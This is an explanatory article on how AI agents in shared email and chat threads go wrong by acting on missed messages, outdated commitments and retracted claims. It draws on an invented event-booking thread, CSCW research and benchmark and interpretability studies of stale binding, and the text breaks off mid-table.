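# AI agents in asynchronous group threads: handling missed messages, outdated commitments and retracted claims

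## What stale context is and how it arises in a shared thread

An AI agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as email, chat or file editing. Companies now place agents where groups of people already work, in email chains, team chats, forums and the comment margins of shared documents. A thread in these places is a series of messages on one matter, and it is asynchronous, meaning that participants read and write at different times. Others may keep writing while an agent is busy or waiting, so what it last read can be out of date by the time it acts. Stale context is material that was correct when the agent read it but no longer matches the thread, the files or the world.

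Agents have only recently joined shared threads. Microsoft (2025) opened a preview in which agents are notified when someone emails them, mentions them in an email conversation or tags them in a comment on a Word document. By May 2026 the preview included what Microsoft calls an AI teammate, an agent with its own mailbox, a place in group conversations and an entry in the company directory under a manager. OpenAI introduced agents for whole teams in April 2026. Its *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* describes a sample agent that pulls data every Friday and shares a report with the team. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agents App in Slack* explains that a team using Slack, a workplace chat service, can have its agent answer all relevant messages or only those that mention it. The agent in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Tag* (2026) works with everyone in a Slack channel. Anyone there can pick up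 where the last person left off, and the agent can schedule tasks for itself over hours or days. Anthropic's *Work with Claude Tag* lists chasing approvals among the agent's uses, with follow-ups that continue until the approval is given.

### What the model has in front of it

A runtime is the software that sits between the model and the channel. It assembles the model's input, carries out its tool calls and delivers messages to it. The text that the runtime sends to the model is the model's context. OpenClaw's *Context*, a manual page for one such runtime, lists instructions, the conversation so far, tool results, attachments and summaries of older material as parts of the context. Memory differs from context because it can stay on disk until the runtime loads it. A fact can therefore be on the agent's own machine but missing from the model's context. For instance, OpenClaw cuts long workspace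 files at a set limit and drops old tool results from the prompt while the full transcript stays on disk.

The model also doesn't carry the conversation over from one request to the next. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the interface to the company's Claude models is stateless by default, so the developer sends the full conversation history with every request. The developer can also write Claude's side of that history by hand. A promise the agent made on Monday is available to the model on Wednesday only if the runtime includes it in the text it sends. A beta feature lets the interface store the conversation instead, but the stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request and contains only what passed between the developer and the model.

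A run is one stretch of the agent's work, from the event that starts it until the agent stops or pauses. Pauses can last for days. *Build Long-running AI agents that pause, resume, and never lose context* (Saboo and Dong, 2026), a Google tutorial, describes an agent that arranges a new employee's paperwork, accounts and laptop before the first day. The agent sends a welcome packet and goes dormant, and the runtime saves its state as a checkpoint. When the employee signs the contract days later, the signing system calls a web address. A handler then loads the checkpoint, sets the current step to "documents signed" and passes the model a one-line notice of the signature. The checkpoint preserves the agent's place in the process, but the employee's start date, which the agent stored before the pause, may have changed since then, and the handler does not recheck it.

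### The North Hall thread

An invented thread of seven messages shows what can happen during such a pause.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Monday 9:00 | Chen writes that North Hall holds 200. |
| Monday 9:05 | Ana picks North Hall for a launch on 14 May with 150 guests and asks the agent to book it once Ben approves the cost. |
| Monday 9:10 | The agent promises to book the hall and to send invitations on Wednesday at noon, then pauses. |
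| Tuesday 10:00 | Chen withdraws the figure: the hall holds 120. |
| Tuesday 11:00 | Ana moves the launch to 21 May. |
| Tuesday 11:20 | Dana answers Monday's message with "14 May works for me". |
| Wednesday 9:00 | Ben writes "Approved", which wakes the agent. |

Suppose the runtime loads Monday's checkpoint and adds only Ben's message. The model's context then contains a hall for 200, a launch on 14 May with 150 guests, the model's own promise, and the approval it was waiting for. Each step it takes is reasonable given that context, but it books a hall thirty places too small for a day when there is no launch, and at noon it invites 150 people.

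Real runtimes can end up in this position. CNOE's *Delta Thread Context for Slack Bot*, a design document for an open-source bot, notes that the bot's checkpoints hold the messages between the agent and its users but not what other people or bots posted in the thread. The bot therefore fetches the whole thread again at every turn, though the developers plan to fetch only the new part. By contrast, a Claude Tag session resumes whenever the next message arrives in its thread, according to Anthropic, so Chen's correction would have triggered the agent on Tuesday.

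### Unseen messages, outdated commitments, retracted claims

The most obvious problem in the thread is that the agent has not seen some of the messages. Chen, Ana and Dana all wrote while it was dormant, and a model cannot consider messages that are not in its context. Fetching them solves this problem, but two others remain.

An outdated commitment is a promise that no longer fits the plan. The agent promised to book North Hall for 14 May if Ben approved the cost, and to send invitations on Wednesday at noon. Ana's new date made both promises outdated, though nobody cancelled either. Ben's approval may also be outdated. If he had read only Monday's request, he approved the price of a hall on 14 May, and the price a week later could be different. Dana agreed to a day that Ana had given up twenty minutes earlier. Her reply is the newest mention of a date in the thread, so an agent that trusted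 the latest message on each point would go back to the wrong day.

The other is the retracted claim. Chen no longer stands by the figure of 200, but Ana picked the hall five minutes after Chen posted that figure, and her choice is still in the thread with nothing to mark it as doubtful.

Ana's change and Chen's each replace an old value with a new one, but only one of the old values was ever true. The launch was on 14 May until Tuesday at 11:00, when a later date replaced it, whereas North Hall never held 200. Boutilier (1995), in *Generalized Update*, distinguishes belief update, which responds to a changing world, from belief revision, which takes in new information about a world that has stayed the same, and argues that routine belief change involves both. Tuesday morning has one of each, an hour apart. The difference matters for anything the agent did using the old values. If it had told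 a caterer on Monday that the launch was on 14 May, the caterer would now need to hear about the change. If it had said that the room holds 200, the caterer would need a correction, and any plan based on that number would have been wrong from the start.

### Three points at which an update can fail

Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, define staleness exactly for files and other sources that an agent reads through tools. Let $o_i$ be what the agent got when it read a source $R$ at step $i$, and let $C^j$ be its context at a later step $j$. Then

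$$\text{stale}(o_i, j) \iff o_i \in C^j \ \land\ o_i \neq \text{read}_j(R).$$

A tool result does not update when its source changes, so an old reading is stale if it is still in the context and a fresh reading would return something different. In their example, an agent reads in a shop's configuration file that shipping is free for orders of 100 or more. The threshold in the file is then lowered to 50 without the agent seeing the change. When asked about an order of 60, the agent answers that it does not qualify for free shipping.

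A thread only partly fits this definition. The thread as a whole changes like any other source, so a model that rereads it on Wednesday finds messages that weren't there on Monday. But Chen's Monday message still says 200, because people in a thread usually correct themselves by adding a message and leaving the old one unchanged. Rereading therefore adds the corrected figure of 120 without removing the 200. The 200 was already wrong on Monday, when the message was correct only as a record that Chen stood by that number. After rereading, the model has both figures in its context and still has to use the right one and work out what else the correction changes.

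An update can therefore fail to reach the model at all. A pause is one cause, and Claude Tag's documentation shows several more. When someone tags the agent partway into a thread, it receives only some of the thread's messages, and Anthropic advises people to restate anything critical. According to the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *How Claude Tag works*, the agent received up to 50 messages from the start of the thread, so in a long thread it could miss the most recent ones. At the top level of a channel, the agent stops reading once about 100 messages have arrived since it last posted, until someone mentions it again. It now receives a note with the old and new wording when a message is edited, but it receives nothing when a reply is deleted. Chen's Monday message opened the thread, and deleting a thread's first message makes the agent stop work there. But if Chen had given the figure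 in a later reply and then deleted that reply without telling anyone, the agent would have kept the 200 with no sign that anything was wrong.

A model can also answer from an old value when the update is in its context. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, call this error stale binding. In their example, a meal preference changes from gluten-free to Mediterranean, and a model that still answers "gluten-free" has found the right variable but its old value. Even frontier models make this error with the complete history available when there are many interdependent updates. In the North Hall thread, a model failing this way would have Chen's correction in its context and still describe a hall for 200.

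A model can also retrieve a new fact and still fail to act on it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found this gap to be pervasive. It tested models on conversations in which one fact undermines another and nobody points it out. For example, a user who cycles to work every day mentions a broken leg months later, then asks for a commuting plan. *STALE* asked three questions about each case. The first asks whether the old belief still holds, the second assumes that it does, and the third requests something that depends on the new state. For North Hall, these might be whether the hall still takes 200, how many more guests Ana can add given that it takes 200, and a request to send out the invitations.

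Nobody in the North Hall thread writes that the hall is too small. That becomes clear only when Chen's capacity figure of 120 is compared with Ana's headcount of 150. The booking then no longer works, Ben's approval can no longer be used, and the invitations name the wrong venue. The software that Liu and colleagues built does not make these inferences. It repairs stale tool results in the context but does not revise summaries, plans or decisions that the model derived from them. Common advice can make the problem worse. Slack's *Context management* tells developers to keep a compact record of goal, constraints and decisions instead of refetching entire threads, though it also tells them to confirm the goal and constraints with the user before significant actions. A compact record from Monday might well contain the decision "North Hall, 14 May" but not the capacity figure behind it, so nothing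 in the record would link Chen's correction to the booking.

Which failure occurred matters because the fixes are largely different. Fetching more messages won't help if the model already had the correction and failed to use it, and even a model that handles corrections perfectly can't act on one that the runtime never delivers.

### Stale context and long context

A context can also be too long, which is a different problem from being stale. Saboo and Dong describe this problem in processes that run for weeks. The history fills up with old tool output and duplicate instructions, each replay costs more, and the model starts to confuse which step it is on or "remember" approvals that nobody gave. A shorter, cleaner context helps in those cases. But the North Hall thread goes stale with only seven messages, which would fit into any current model's window many times over.

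Guo and colleagues separated the effect of old values from the effect of length. They gave models prompts of equal length, some of which reassigned the variable they asked about many times and some of which never did. Models that returned old values after 64 reassignments answered every equally long prompt without reassignments correctly. Length alone did not cause the error, though it made the error worse when the prompt contained old values. Shortening a thread can even introduce stale context. A summary written on Monday evening would save space, but by Tuesday at 11:00 it would have the wrong capacity and the wrong date.

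### What the agent should do on Wednesday

At 9:00 on Wednesday the agent should not book anything. It should write in the thread that North Hall holds 120 people, too few for Ana's 150 guests, and ask Ana which hall or guest number she wants for 21 May. It should tell Ben that it will give him the new cost before booking. It should also say that the invitations will not go out at noon, and ask Dana whether 21 May works.

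## What people need to know to work together in a shared thread

People missed messages and answered the wrong question long before agents joined their threads. Researchers in computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), the study of how groups work together through computers, have looked closely at what group members keep track of and how they find it out. The main studies date from 1991 to 2008 and studied people. An agent in a thread has to keep track of much the same things, though it can't use all the methods people use.

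### Establishing that a message was understood

Sending a message does not guarantee that anyone has understood it. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe a message as grounded when people mutually believe that its recipients understood it well enough for the purpose at hand. To ground a message, one person first presents it and the other then gives evidence of having understood it. In a conversation that Clark and Brennan analyse, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She checks the question ("have a car?"), he confirms it ("yeah"), and only then does she answer no. Although he had already spoken the question, he did not succeed in asking it until he confirmed what she had heard.

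The evidence can be an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", a reply that fits, or continued attention. People want more evidence when exact details matter. In calls to British directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time.

Ben's "Approved" in the North Hall thread is a next turn that fits. It shows he understood that someone wanted his approval, but it doesn't show which hall, date and price he had in mind. If he had repeated them, as the callers did with telephone numbers, the agent could have compared them with the current plan.

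How people ground a message also depends on the medium. Clark and Brennan list eight properties that a medium may have or lack, and compare seven media, including email and the keyboard chat of the time.

| Property | Email | Keyboard chat | What people lose without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence: they share the same surroundings | No | No | Pointing at something or holding it up |
| Visibility: they can see each other | No | No | Nods, glances and puzzled looks |
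| Audibility: they communicate by speaking | No | No | Intonation and the timing of speech |
| Cotemporality: a message arrives roughly as its author produces it | No | Yes | Quick evidence that it arrived, and easy correction by the other person |
| Simultaneity: both can send and receive at once | No | No | Acknowledgements while the other person is still going |
| Sequentiality: turns stay in order | No | Yes | Seeing at once what a message answers |
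| Reviewability: earlier messages remain available | Yes | Yes | Checking what someone wrote |
| Revisability: the author can revise before sending | Yes | No | Fixing a mistake before anyone sees it |

Today's team chat doesn't match either column. People often answer hours later, so a chat thread can lack cotemporality just as email does. They can also edit a message after sending it, whereas Clark and Brennan considered only revision before sending. Someone who rereads an edited message may therefore see different words from the ones earlier readers acted on.

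Without cotemporality, silence is hard to interpret. Clark and Brennan note that a person who doesn't answer an email may not have received, read or understood it, or may have read it and chosen not to reply. Changing speakers also takes more effort in writing, so people try to do more in each turn. Clark and Brennan cite a study in which tutors taught students to assemble a pump. On the telephone, the tutors had the student find a part before explaining what to do with it, but at a keyboard they put both steps into one instruction. Ana's Monday message likewise combines a hall, a date, a guest count and a condition, so a one-word reply doesn't show how much of it the reader took in.

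*Seeing eye to eye* (Carletta, 2002) notes that researchers had studied grounding primarily in the laboratory, with pairs talking face to face. In a group, one person may have understood a change while another has not opened the message. An agent would therefore need to keep a separate record of what each person knows, since a reply from Ana does not show whether Ben has understood.

### Knowing what the others are doing

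People also learn a lot about their colleagues' work without anyone telling them. *Awareness and Coordination in Shared Workspaces* (Dourish and Bellotti, 1992) defines awareness as "an understanding of the activities of others" that provides a context for one's own activity. This includes knowing what a colleague is producing and what that work means for the group's goals.

Dourish and Bellotti analysed videotapes of four groups of three designers using ShrEdit, an editor in which several people could type in the same document at once. The designers sat in separate places with an audio or video link and had 90 minutes to design an unstaffed post office. They kept moving between independent work and close discussion of a single item, at moments that nobody could have planned. One would often stop typing to watch the others' text appear, which might start a debate or a reorganisation of the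 document. They warned each other about changes that affected someone else's work. One group gave each member a window that only that member wrote in but everyone could read. ShrEdit had commands for finding and following a colleague in the document, but the designers found them clumsy and preferred to ask. Dourish and Bellotti report no comparison with groups that lacked the shared view, so their study shows how people used awareness of each other's work but gives little evidence of how much it improved their designs.

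Dourish and Bellotti also explain why status reports are a poor substitute. The writer does the work for other people's benefit and has to guess what they will need and when. Dourish and Bellotti would rather have the software collect this information and show it in the document itself. For example, a simple bar in the margin can mark changed text, which also helps people who were away when it changed.

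Gutwin and Greenberg (2001), in *A Descriptive Framework of Workspace Awareness for Real-Time Groupware*, break awareness down into questions. Those about the present cover who is there, what they are doing and why, which object they are working on, where they are looking, and what they can see and reach. Those about the past cover how an object reached its current state, when something happened, who was there at the time, and what a person has been doing. They leave out the future because it has to be inferred. They based the framework on earlier research and their own observations, and intended it for two to five people working at the same time on a shared surface such as a whiteboard.

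People can answer these questions less easily in a thread than at a whiteboard. Gutwin and Greenberg describe three ways of getting the answers: watching people's bodies, noticing changes in the objects they work on, and listening to what they say. As an example of the first, they cite a study of piloting teams in which pilots spent over 60% of their time looking across at their partner's display while the partner was operating it. People in a thread can't watch each other this way. If Chen spent Monday afternoon checking the capacity of North Hall, the others had no sign of it until the correction appeared on Tuesday. People can still see changes to a shared document, much as an air traffic controller in Gutwin and Greenberg's observations could infer a colleague's actions when an aircraft's status changed from "approaching" to "landed".

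In a thread, their question about what a person can see becomes a question about which messages that person has read. Dana's "14 May works for me" makes sense if she had not yet seen Ana's new date.

### Replies that come apart from what they answer

Dana's reply is an example of a common problem. *Interactional coherence in CMC* (Herring, 1999) surveyed research on text-only computer communication and found "a high degree of disrupted adjacency", meaning that other messages often separate a reply from the message it answers. Exchanges also overlapped, and topics decayed quickly. *LOL, what a tangled Web we weave* (Garley, 2008) summarises Herring's argument that these problems arise partly because the system orders messages without regard to what they respond to. These findings suggest that chat users can't count on sequentiality, which Clark and Brennan had listed among the properties of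 keyboard chat.

Garley gives a precise test for this kind of disorder. Let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the positions of a message and its reply, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ those of another such pair. The two pairs are tangled when

$$a_1 < b_1 < a_2 < b_2.$$

The order $a_1 < b_1 < b_2 < a_2$ is harmless because one exchange falls entirely inside the other. In the car example, "have a car?" and "yeah" both come between the first question and its answer.

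*Conversational Coherence in Instant Messaging and Getting Work Done* (Woerner, Yates and Orlikowski, 2006) gives an example from a small software company. Frank asks Sam to go easier on a client. Eight seconds later Sam, who had evidently been typing at the same time, writes about going to bed and the next day's plans. Frank says "ok", and Sam adds another task and only then apologises for having been "a little cross". A reader who matched each message to the one before it would think Sam was apologising for the task list.

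The researchers analysed one month of the team's chat, 8,271 messages, mostly from one member's logs. Conversations between two people recovered quickly from such disruptions. Disruptions were more common and harder to sort out with three or four people, although the team repaired most of them within ten turns. The logs also contain 34 one-line questions and announcements that got no answer within five minutes. Ten of these were answers to an earlier conversation, 15 got a reply in the next one, and the team never picked up the other nine. The study covers only one team, whose members knew each other well, but in their chat a lack of early reply usually did not mean refusal.

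Participants may find a group chat much easier to follow than its transcript suggests. *Text Chat In Action*, by O'Neill and Martin, uses chat transcripts to describe the routine ways people keep a conversation coherent. A software team in the study opened a separate window for each conversation, gave each person a colour, put asides in parentheses and addressed people by name. An agent that receives the messages as plain text in order of arrival gets the names and parentheses but not the windows or colours.

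How far a conversation drifts depends on who runs it. *Pedagogical Implications of Synchronous Computer Chat* (Herring, 1999) compared 1,540 messages from an online pharmacy class with 338 from a social chat. More than three quarters of the class's messages stayed strictly on topic, compared with half of the social ones. The teachers achieved this by asking most of the questions and steering students back to the lesson, which made participation less equal. The comparison is small, with only three sessions from each group, but it suggests that an agent should be especially wary of relying on message order in a thread that nobody is leading.

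### Keeping track of unfinished matters

Some messages get no reply because their recipient hasn't finished with them. Whittaker and Sidner (1996), in *Email Overload*, interviewed 20 office workers at the software company Lotus and counted the messages in 18 of their mailboxes. The workers received an average of 49 messages a day. Their inboxes would have been nearly empty if they had dealt with each message when they read it, but the paper's figures for separate groups of users imply an average of about 1,600 messages per inbox. The paper itself reports an average of 2,482, which appears to include filed mail.

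People left messages in their inboxes as reminders that something remained to be done. Some messages asked for work that would take days, some were long documents to read, and some were of uncertain importance until later messages clarified it. Others belonged to conversations in which the user was waiting for information or still had to reply. Five participants had tried moving unfinished items into a separate "to do" folder, but four gave it up because they had to remember to open it. The fifth had placed the folder just above her new mail, where she couldn't miss it.

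The inbox worked badly as a reminder once it filled up. Five people who filed or deleted messages daily kept about 43 messages in their inboxes, which fit on two screens. The six who didn't use folders had more than 3,000 and admitted they sometimes overlooked important tasks. Missing context made this worse. One user complained that a colleague sent one-line answers without including the original message.

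*Revisiting Whittaker & Sidner's "Email Overload" Ten Years Later* (Fisher, Brush and colleagues, 2006) examined 600 mailboxes at a high-tech company. Inboxes were still large, at about the same size as a decade earlier, while archives had grown tenfold. Most users fell somewhere in the middle, with little sign of the distinct strategies that Whittaker and Sidner had described, so their three types of user may not be general.

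### What to track in a thread

Together, these studies suggest several things for an agent to track, few of which appear in a thread as a single message that the agent could look up.

| What to track | Who needs it | How a thread shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Who is taking part | Anyone addressing the group | Names, member lists and notices of people joining; silent readers may not appear |
| What each person has read and understood | Anyone relying on that person's agreement | A reply that repeats the details; silence is ambiguous |
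| Which message a reply answers | Anyone reading the reply later | A quotation, a name, a reply link or matching words; order alone is unreliable |
| Who is working on what | Anyone about to start or change related work | Announcements and edits to shared files; work in progress is mostly invisible |
| How a plan or document reached its current state | Anyone building on it | Earlier messages and version history, if nobody has deleted them |
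| What is unfinished and who owes the next step | The person who owes it and the person waiting | Open questions and promises with no report of completion, often far apart |

### How an agent differs from a human colleague

An agent's clearest advantage over people is that it can easily reread a whole thread before each step. The Lotus employees could not go back through thousands of messages whenever a new one arrived, and Herring pointed out that long, tangled exchanges burden memory. By rereading, an agent can answer most of Gutwin and Greenberg's questions about the past, as long as the messages still exist.

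An agent has much less access to what is happening in the thread now. The software team left their chat windows open all day and glanced at them between other tasks. The Lotus employees came across old tasks while looking at new mail. A dormant agent does neither. If it reread the thread on Wednesday, it would see Chen's correction, but a colleague who saw that message arrive on Tuesday could have started looking for another hall 23 hours earlier. If an agent writes its open tasks to a file that the runtime doesn't load, the list is no more useful than the abandoned "to do" folders. Something has to wake the agent when the thread changes, or at set times, and load the list into the model's context.

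Colleagues cannot see what the agent has read. If it answered Ben on Wednesday with "Thanks, booking it now", the reply would fit his message, and the others might assume that the agent had also read Tuesday's messages. But an agent running from Monday's checkpoint would not have read them. The software could show the last message delivered to the agent unobtrusively, as Dourish and Bellotti recommend for people's activity. Colleagues would then know that the message had reached the model's context, but not whether the model had used it.

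Repeating the details would be better evidence. Before booking, the agent could write "North Hall, capacity 120 (Chen, Tuesday), for 150 guests on 21 May (Ana, Tuesday)", and anyone in the thread could see both the conflict and where the numbers came from. This is an inference from how people confirm telephone numbers, since none of these studies included an agent. However, Clark and Brennan argue that people try to minimise the effort of everyone in the conversation, and a message that takes an agent almost no effort to write still takes each colleague time to read. A small read marker is enough for routine replies, and the agent can save the full details for steps such as bookings, payments and invitations, where a wrong value would be expensive.

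## Why models answer with outdated information that has been corrected

Even if the runtime gives the agent's model the whole North Hall thread on Wednesday morning, including Chen's correction and Ana's new date, the model may still answer "200" or "14 May". This is the stale binding that Guo and colleagues describe. How often it happens depends mostly on the model, the number of old values and how the thread mentions them.

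### Interference from repeated updates

People who learn several answers to the same cue, one after another, can have trouble recalling the latest one, which psychologists call proactive interference. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested language models for this by giving each model a stream of updates to 46 categories, such as "visual art: Pollock" and later "visual art: Basquiat", and asking for the latest value in every category. Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of updates per category doubled, and most wrong answers were earlier values from the right category. Asking about more categories at once also lowered accuracy, even in a stream of fixed length. Llama 4 Maverick dropped from nearly 100% on two categories to under 5% on all 46.

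Telling the models to forget all previous updates to a category raised accuracy by less than ten percentage points at 100 updates, and the errors then clustered on the values just before the instruction. Adding a made-up exchange to the prompt worked better. In it, the user asks for the current values, the assistant gives invented ones, and the user announces a new task. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well after 150 updates as it otherwise did after 30 to 45. But the exchange makes the model discount everything before it, and an agent in a thread still needs some of that information. For example, Ana's guest count of 150 still holds, and it is in the same Monday message as the old date.

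These experiments ended in May 2025. *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last* (Chattaraj and Raj, 2026) reports a similar test of 39 models, which were asked for either the first or the latest value. Average accuracy on the latest value fell from 94% with three values per category to 3% with 300, while accuracy on the first value fell only to 25%. All 39 models were worse at recalling the latest value, whereas people usually show the opposite pattern. But the models differed widely. On a scale with a maximum of about 188, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 170 for latest values and OpenAI's o1 scored 22.

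A single outdated value can be enough to mislead a small model. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) gave two models 74 questions, each with four numbered statements, and told them that higher-numbered statements replaced lower-numbered ones. Both models answered every question correctly when one statement gave the current answer and the other three were unrelated. When a statement with the outdated answer replaced one of the unrelated ones, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, and all 50 errors were the outdated value. The effect may be smaller for a meeting date, because many of the outdated values were true in the real world. For example, one question asked who wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and the update replaced Beaumarchais with Thomas Kyd, so a model that answered "Beaumarchais" may have been drawing on its training as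 well as on the old statement.

### Which models fail, and on what

Guo and colleagues built the Controlled In-Context Memory (CICM) benchmark to find out which wrong value a model returns. A program sets every value and the order of the updates, so the benchmark can sort wrong answers into old values of the right variable, values of another variable, and anything else. The main set has 1,200 dialogues in which one user keeps changing preferences about meals, music and ways of learning.

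They began with a simpler test, in which one variable changes several times among unrelated lines. On 20-line prompts, Qwen2.5-7B was right 91% of the time when the variable had two old values and 51% when it had eight. Across all prompt lengths it failed 333 times. In 331 of those failures it answered with an old value of the right variable, and in the other two it gave a different value from the prompt. With eight old values available, the most recent one accounted for 44% of the old-value errors, far more than the 12.5% expected by chance. Chattaraj and Raj found instead that when there were few updates, wrong answers came mostly from early in the stream, so a developer can't assume which old value a model will return.

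Newer reasoning models do much better. After 256 updates to one value, GPT-4o returned an old value in 32 of 36 cases even when it could reason briefly first, but GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 correctly. In Chattaraj and Raj's test, though, GPT-5 scored only about half as well on latest values as on first values. A likely reason is that they asked about dozens of categories at once, which Wang and Sun found much harder for models than a few.

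Reasoning models also did well when they had to act on the changes. In 24 scenarios, they booked a venue, caterer and shuttle or scheduled sessions in rooms, after up to 96 instructions that could revise or withdraw earlier ones. Given the full history, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 5 each chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 prompts. The remaining responses were cut off, failed or broke the answer format, and none chose a valid but worse action. This is the CICM task most like the North Hall booking, and the results suggest that a strong model with the whole thread in context would usually use the right date and capacity.

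Patel's *Supersede* (2026) supports the same conclusion. GPT-5.4 correctly answered about 92% of questions about updated facts when it had the full conversation in context, but 77% when it had to rely on limited notes that it kept itself. Guo and colleagues used GPT-6 Astra, a newer model, to check 50 CICM dialogues, and it gave the current value in all of them. However, those dialogues were easy, as GPT-4o made no errors on the full set they came from.

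Frontier models fail more often when each update depends on earlier ones. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that move parcels or software builds among 16 slots. Each valid operation rotates the current contents of two, three or four slots, while test runs and aborted operations change nothing. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly answered 9 of 40 questions about what one slot held at the end, and Claude Opus 4.8 correctly answered 18. Nine of Opus's responses reached the output limit without an answer, and its 13 wrong answers each named something the slot had held earlier. Both models answered all 40 questions correctly when given a snapshot of the final state.

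These logs require a long calculation, unlike choosing between 200 and 120. In one wrong answer, Opus worked backwards from the end of the log, traced 210 moves correctly and then picked the wrong slot. The scores therefore show that frontier models can lose track of a changing state even when they have the complete history, but not that they do so for the same reason as Qwen2.5-7B.

In another set of logs, some operations take effect only if a later line confirms them, which is closer to the agent's promise to book once Ben approves. Opus 4.8 answered correctly on 12 of 17 of these logs, compared with 16 of 17 when the log listed each operation where it took effect. With so few logs, the difference could be due to chance.

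### What happens inside the model

The models in these studies are transformers, networks that compute a set of numbers, called a hidden state, for each position in the text at each layer. Attention combines information from different positions by comparing a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position. The resulting scores determine how much each earlier position contributes. Many units called heads do this in parallel. Later text can't change the hidden states of earlier text, so the hidden states for Chen's "200" stay the same after the model reads the correction.

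Models can show stale binding even when their hidden state still contains the current value. Guo and colleagues found this using a probe, a simple classifier trained to read the current value from the hidden state at the answer position. When the model had answered with an old value, the probe gave the current one an average probability of 84.8% in Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 3 to 6% for probes trained on shuffled labels. However, a probe can't show whether the model itself was using this information.

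Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, looked for the same information in eight open models that turn booking conversations into database searches. Both the old and the new value remained readable where the user had mentioned them, but just before the model wrote its search, a probe could barely tell which was current. The timing may explain why this result differs from CICM, where the question names the preference before the model answers. In a separate test, Dokme and Heck recovered values much more reliably after supplying the field's name.

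An old value can influence a model's answer by drawing attention away from the current value. In Qwen2.5-7B, the old values' share of attention to old and current values was 19.4 percentage points higher on failures than on correct answers. Guo and colleagues call this attention drift. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear difference. In five models, conflicting updates moved attention towards old values compared with equally long dialogues without a conflict, even when the answer was right.

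To test for cause and effect, the researchers replaced parts of a failed run with the same parts from a successful one. They made the successful prompts by renaming the earlier variables, so the old values stayed in the text but no longer belonged to the variable in the question. In Qwen2.5-7B, replacing hidden states in late layers closed 78% of the gap between the two runs in how strongly the model favoured the current value. Replacing them in early and middle layers closed none of the gap, and replacing the keys of the old values closed 49%. In Pythia-160M, a very small model, removing the attention heads that promoted old values corrected 38% of such errors, compared with 9% for random heads.

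An early repair can also lose its effect as the conversation continues. In Pythia-160M, replacing the new value's key corrected 93% of failures when the question came right after the update, but only 9% when it came after the rest of the conversation, which mentioned the old value again. Dokme and Heck found a similar change in eight models. Right after an update, all eight depended more on the new mention than on the old one. Four turns later, the difference had disappeared in four models and reversed in the other four.

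### Redirecting attention, or restating the value

If misplaced attention causes the error, redirecting it should correct the answer. Guo and colleagues raised the attention scores of the current value and lowered those of old values in selected heads, without retraining the model. They compared this with a reminder of the current value just before the question. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on CICM preference dialogues.

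| Model | Unchanged | Attention redirected | Value restated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 95 | 99 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28 | 93 | 69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42 | 89 | 65 |
| Mistral-7B | 5 | 81 | 98 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 47 | 92 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38 | 69 | 88 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 41 | 42 | 99 |

The two larger Qwen models received a fixed adjustment, while the other five received one fitted to each prompt. Redirecting attention preserved at least 98% of the answers that were already correct. Its practical use is limited because it requires access to the model's internals, and because the program that selected where to direct attention had already determined the current value and could have answered the question itself. Restating the current value in the prompt also requires knowing that value, but a developer can try it with a closed model too.

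An old value can reach the answer through later text as well as through direct attention to the old mention. Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, tested nine open models on short corrections such as "The meeting is on Thursday. Correction: The meeting is on Monday." Eight of the nine favoured Thursday more than they did in a control where Thursday was the day of a dinner, with its odds against Monday about 2 to 10 times higher. Ding then blocked the answer's attention to the Thursday sentence. In six models this made no difference, and the effect disappeared only when no later position could attend to that sentence, because the old day had reached the answer through later text, including the correction itself.

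This may partly explain why hiding an old mention only sometimes works. Dokme and Heck replayed searches in which a model had used an outdated value, but blocked attention to the place where the user had first given it. That corrected 17 of 28 errors in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 47 of 121 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Hiding random or unrelated text corrected about one in ten errors.

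### A one-layer calculation

Guo and colleagues also describe a simplified transformer with one layer that copies a single value from its context. It copies each value with a probability equal to that value's share of attention. Suppose the current value's attention score is higher by $d$ than the score of each of $k$ old values, which all score the same. Attention weights grow exponentially with the score, so the current value's share is

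$$P(\text{current}) = \frac{e^d}{e^d + k}.$$

With $d = 2$, the current value gets about 7.4 times as much attention as any one old value. Its share is 88% against one old value, 65% against 4, 32% against 16 and 10% against 64. The current value's score is the same in each case, but 16 or 64 old values together receive most of the attention. To keep the current value's share at 65% against 64 old values, $d$ would have to be about 4.8.

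These numbers illustrate the idea but do not measure any frontier model, which has many layers and can learn to follow the order of updates. The calculation also does not explain why models make mistakes when they always give their most likely answer, as they did in most of these tests. Even with 64 old values, each has a share of only 1.4%, so the current value remains the most likely single answer. For a mistake to occur, at least one old value must score higher than the current one, or later layers must combine the old values in some way.

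Position can produce such a reversal. Many models use rotary position encoding, under which an attention score can rise and fall with distance instead of steadily decreasing. In one worked example, the current value is one position from the question, the old value is five positions away, and the current value has a 6 to 1 advantage. Moving both values five positions further back gives the old value that advantage, although their order hasn't changed. One attention head in Pythia-160M showed a milder reversal when the model answered incorrectly. The strongest old value was slightly ahead of the current one, and the old values together received 60% of the attention given to old and current values.

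### Dana's reply

Dana's message near the end of the thread, "14 May works for me", repeats an old date. Half of the CICM preference dialogues contain a similar message, in which the user is "still thinking about" an old choice. Guo and colleagues tested two alternatives to this message in the same 600 dialogues. One said that the old choice was no longer current, and the other was neutral text. The table shows how often each model answered with an old value.

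| Message near the question | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
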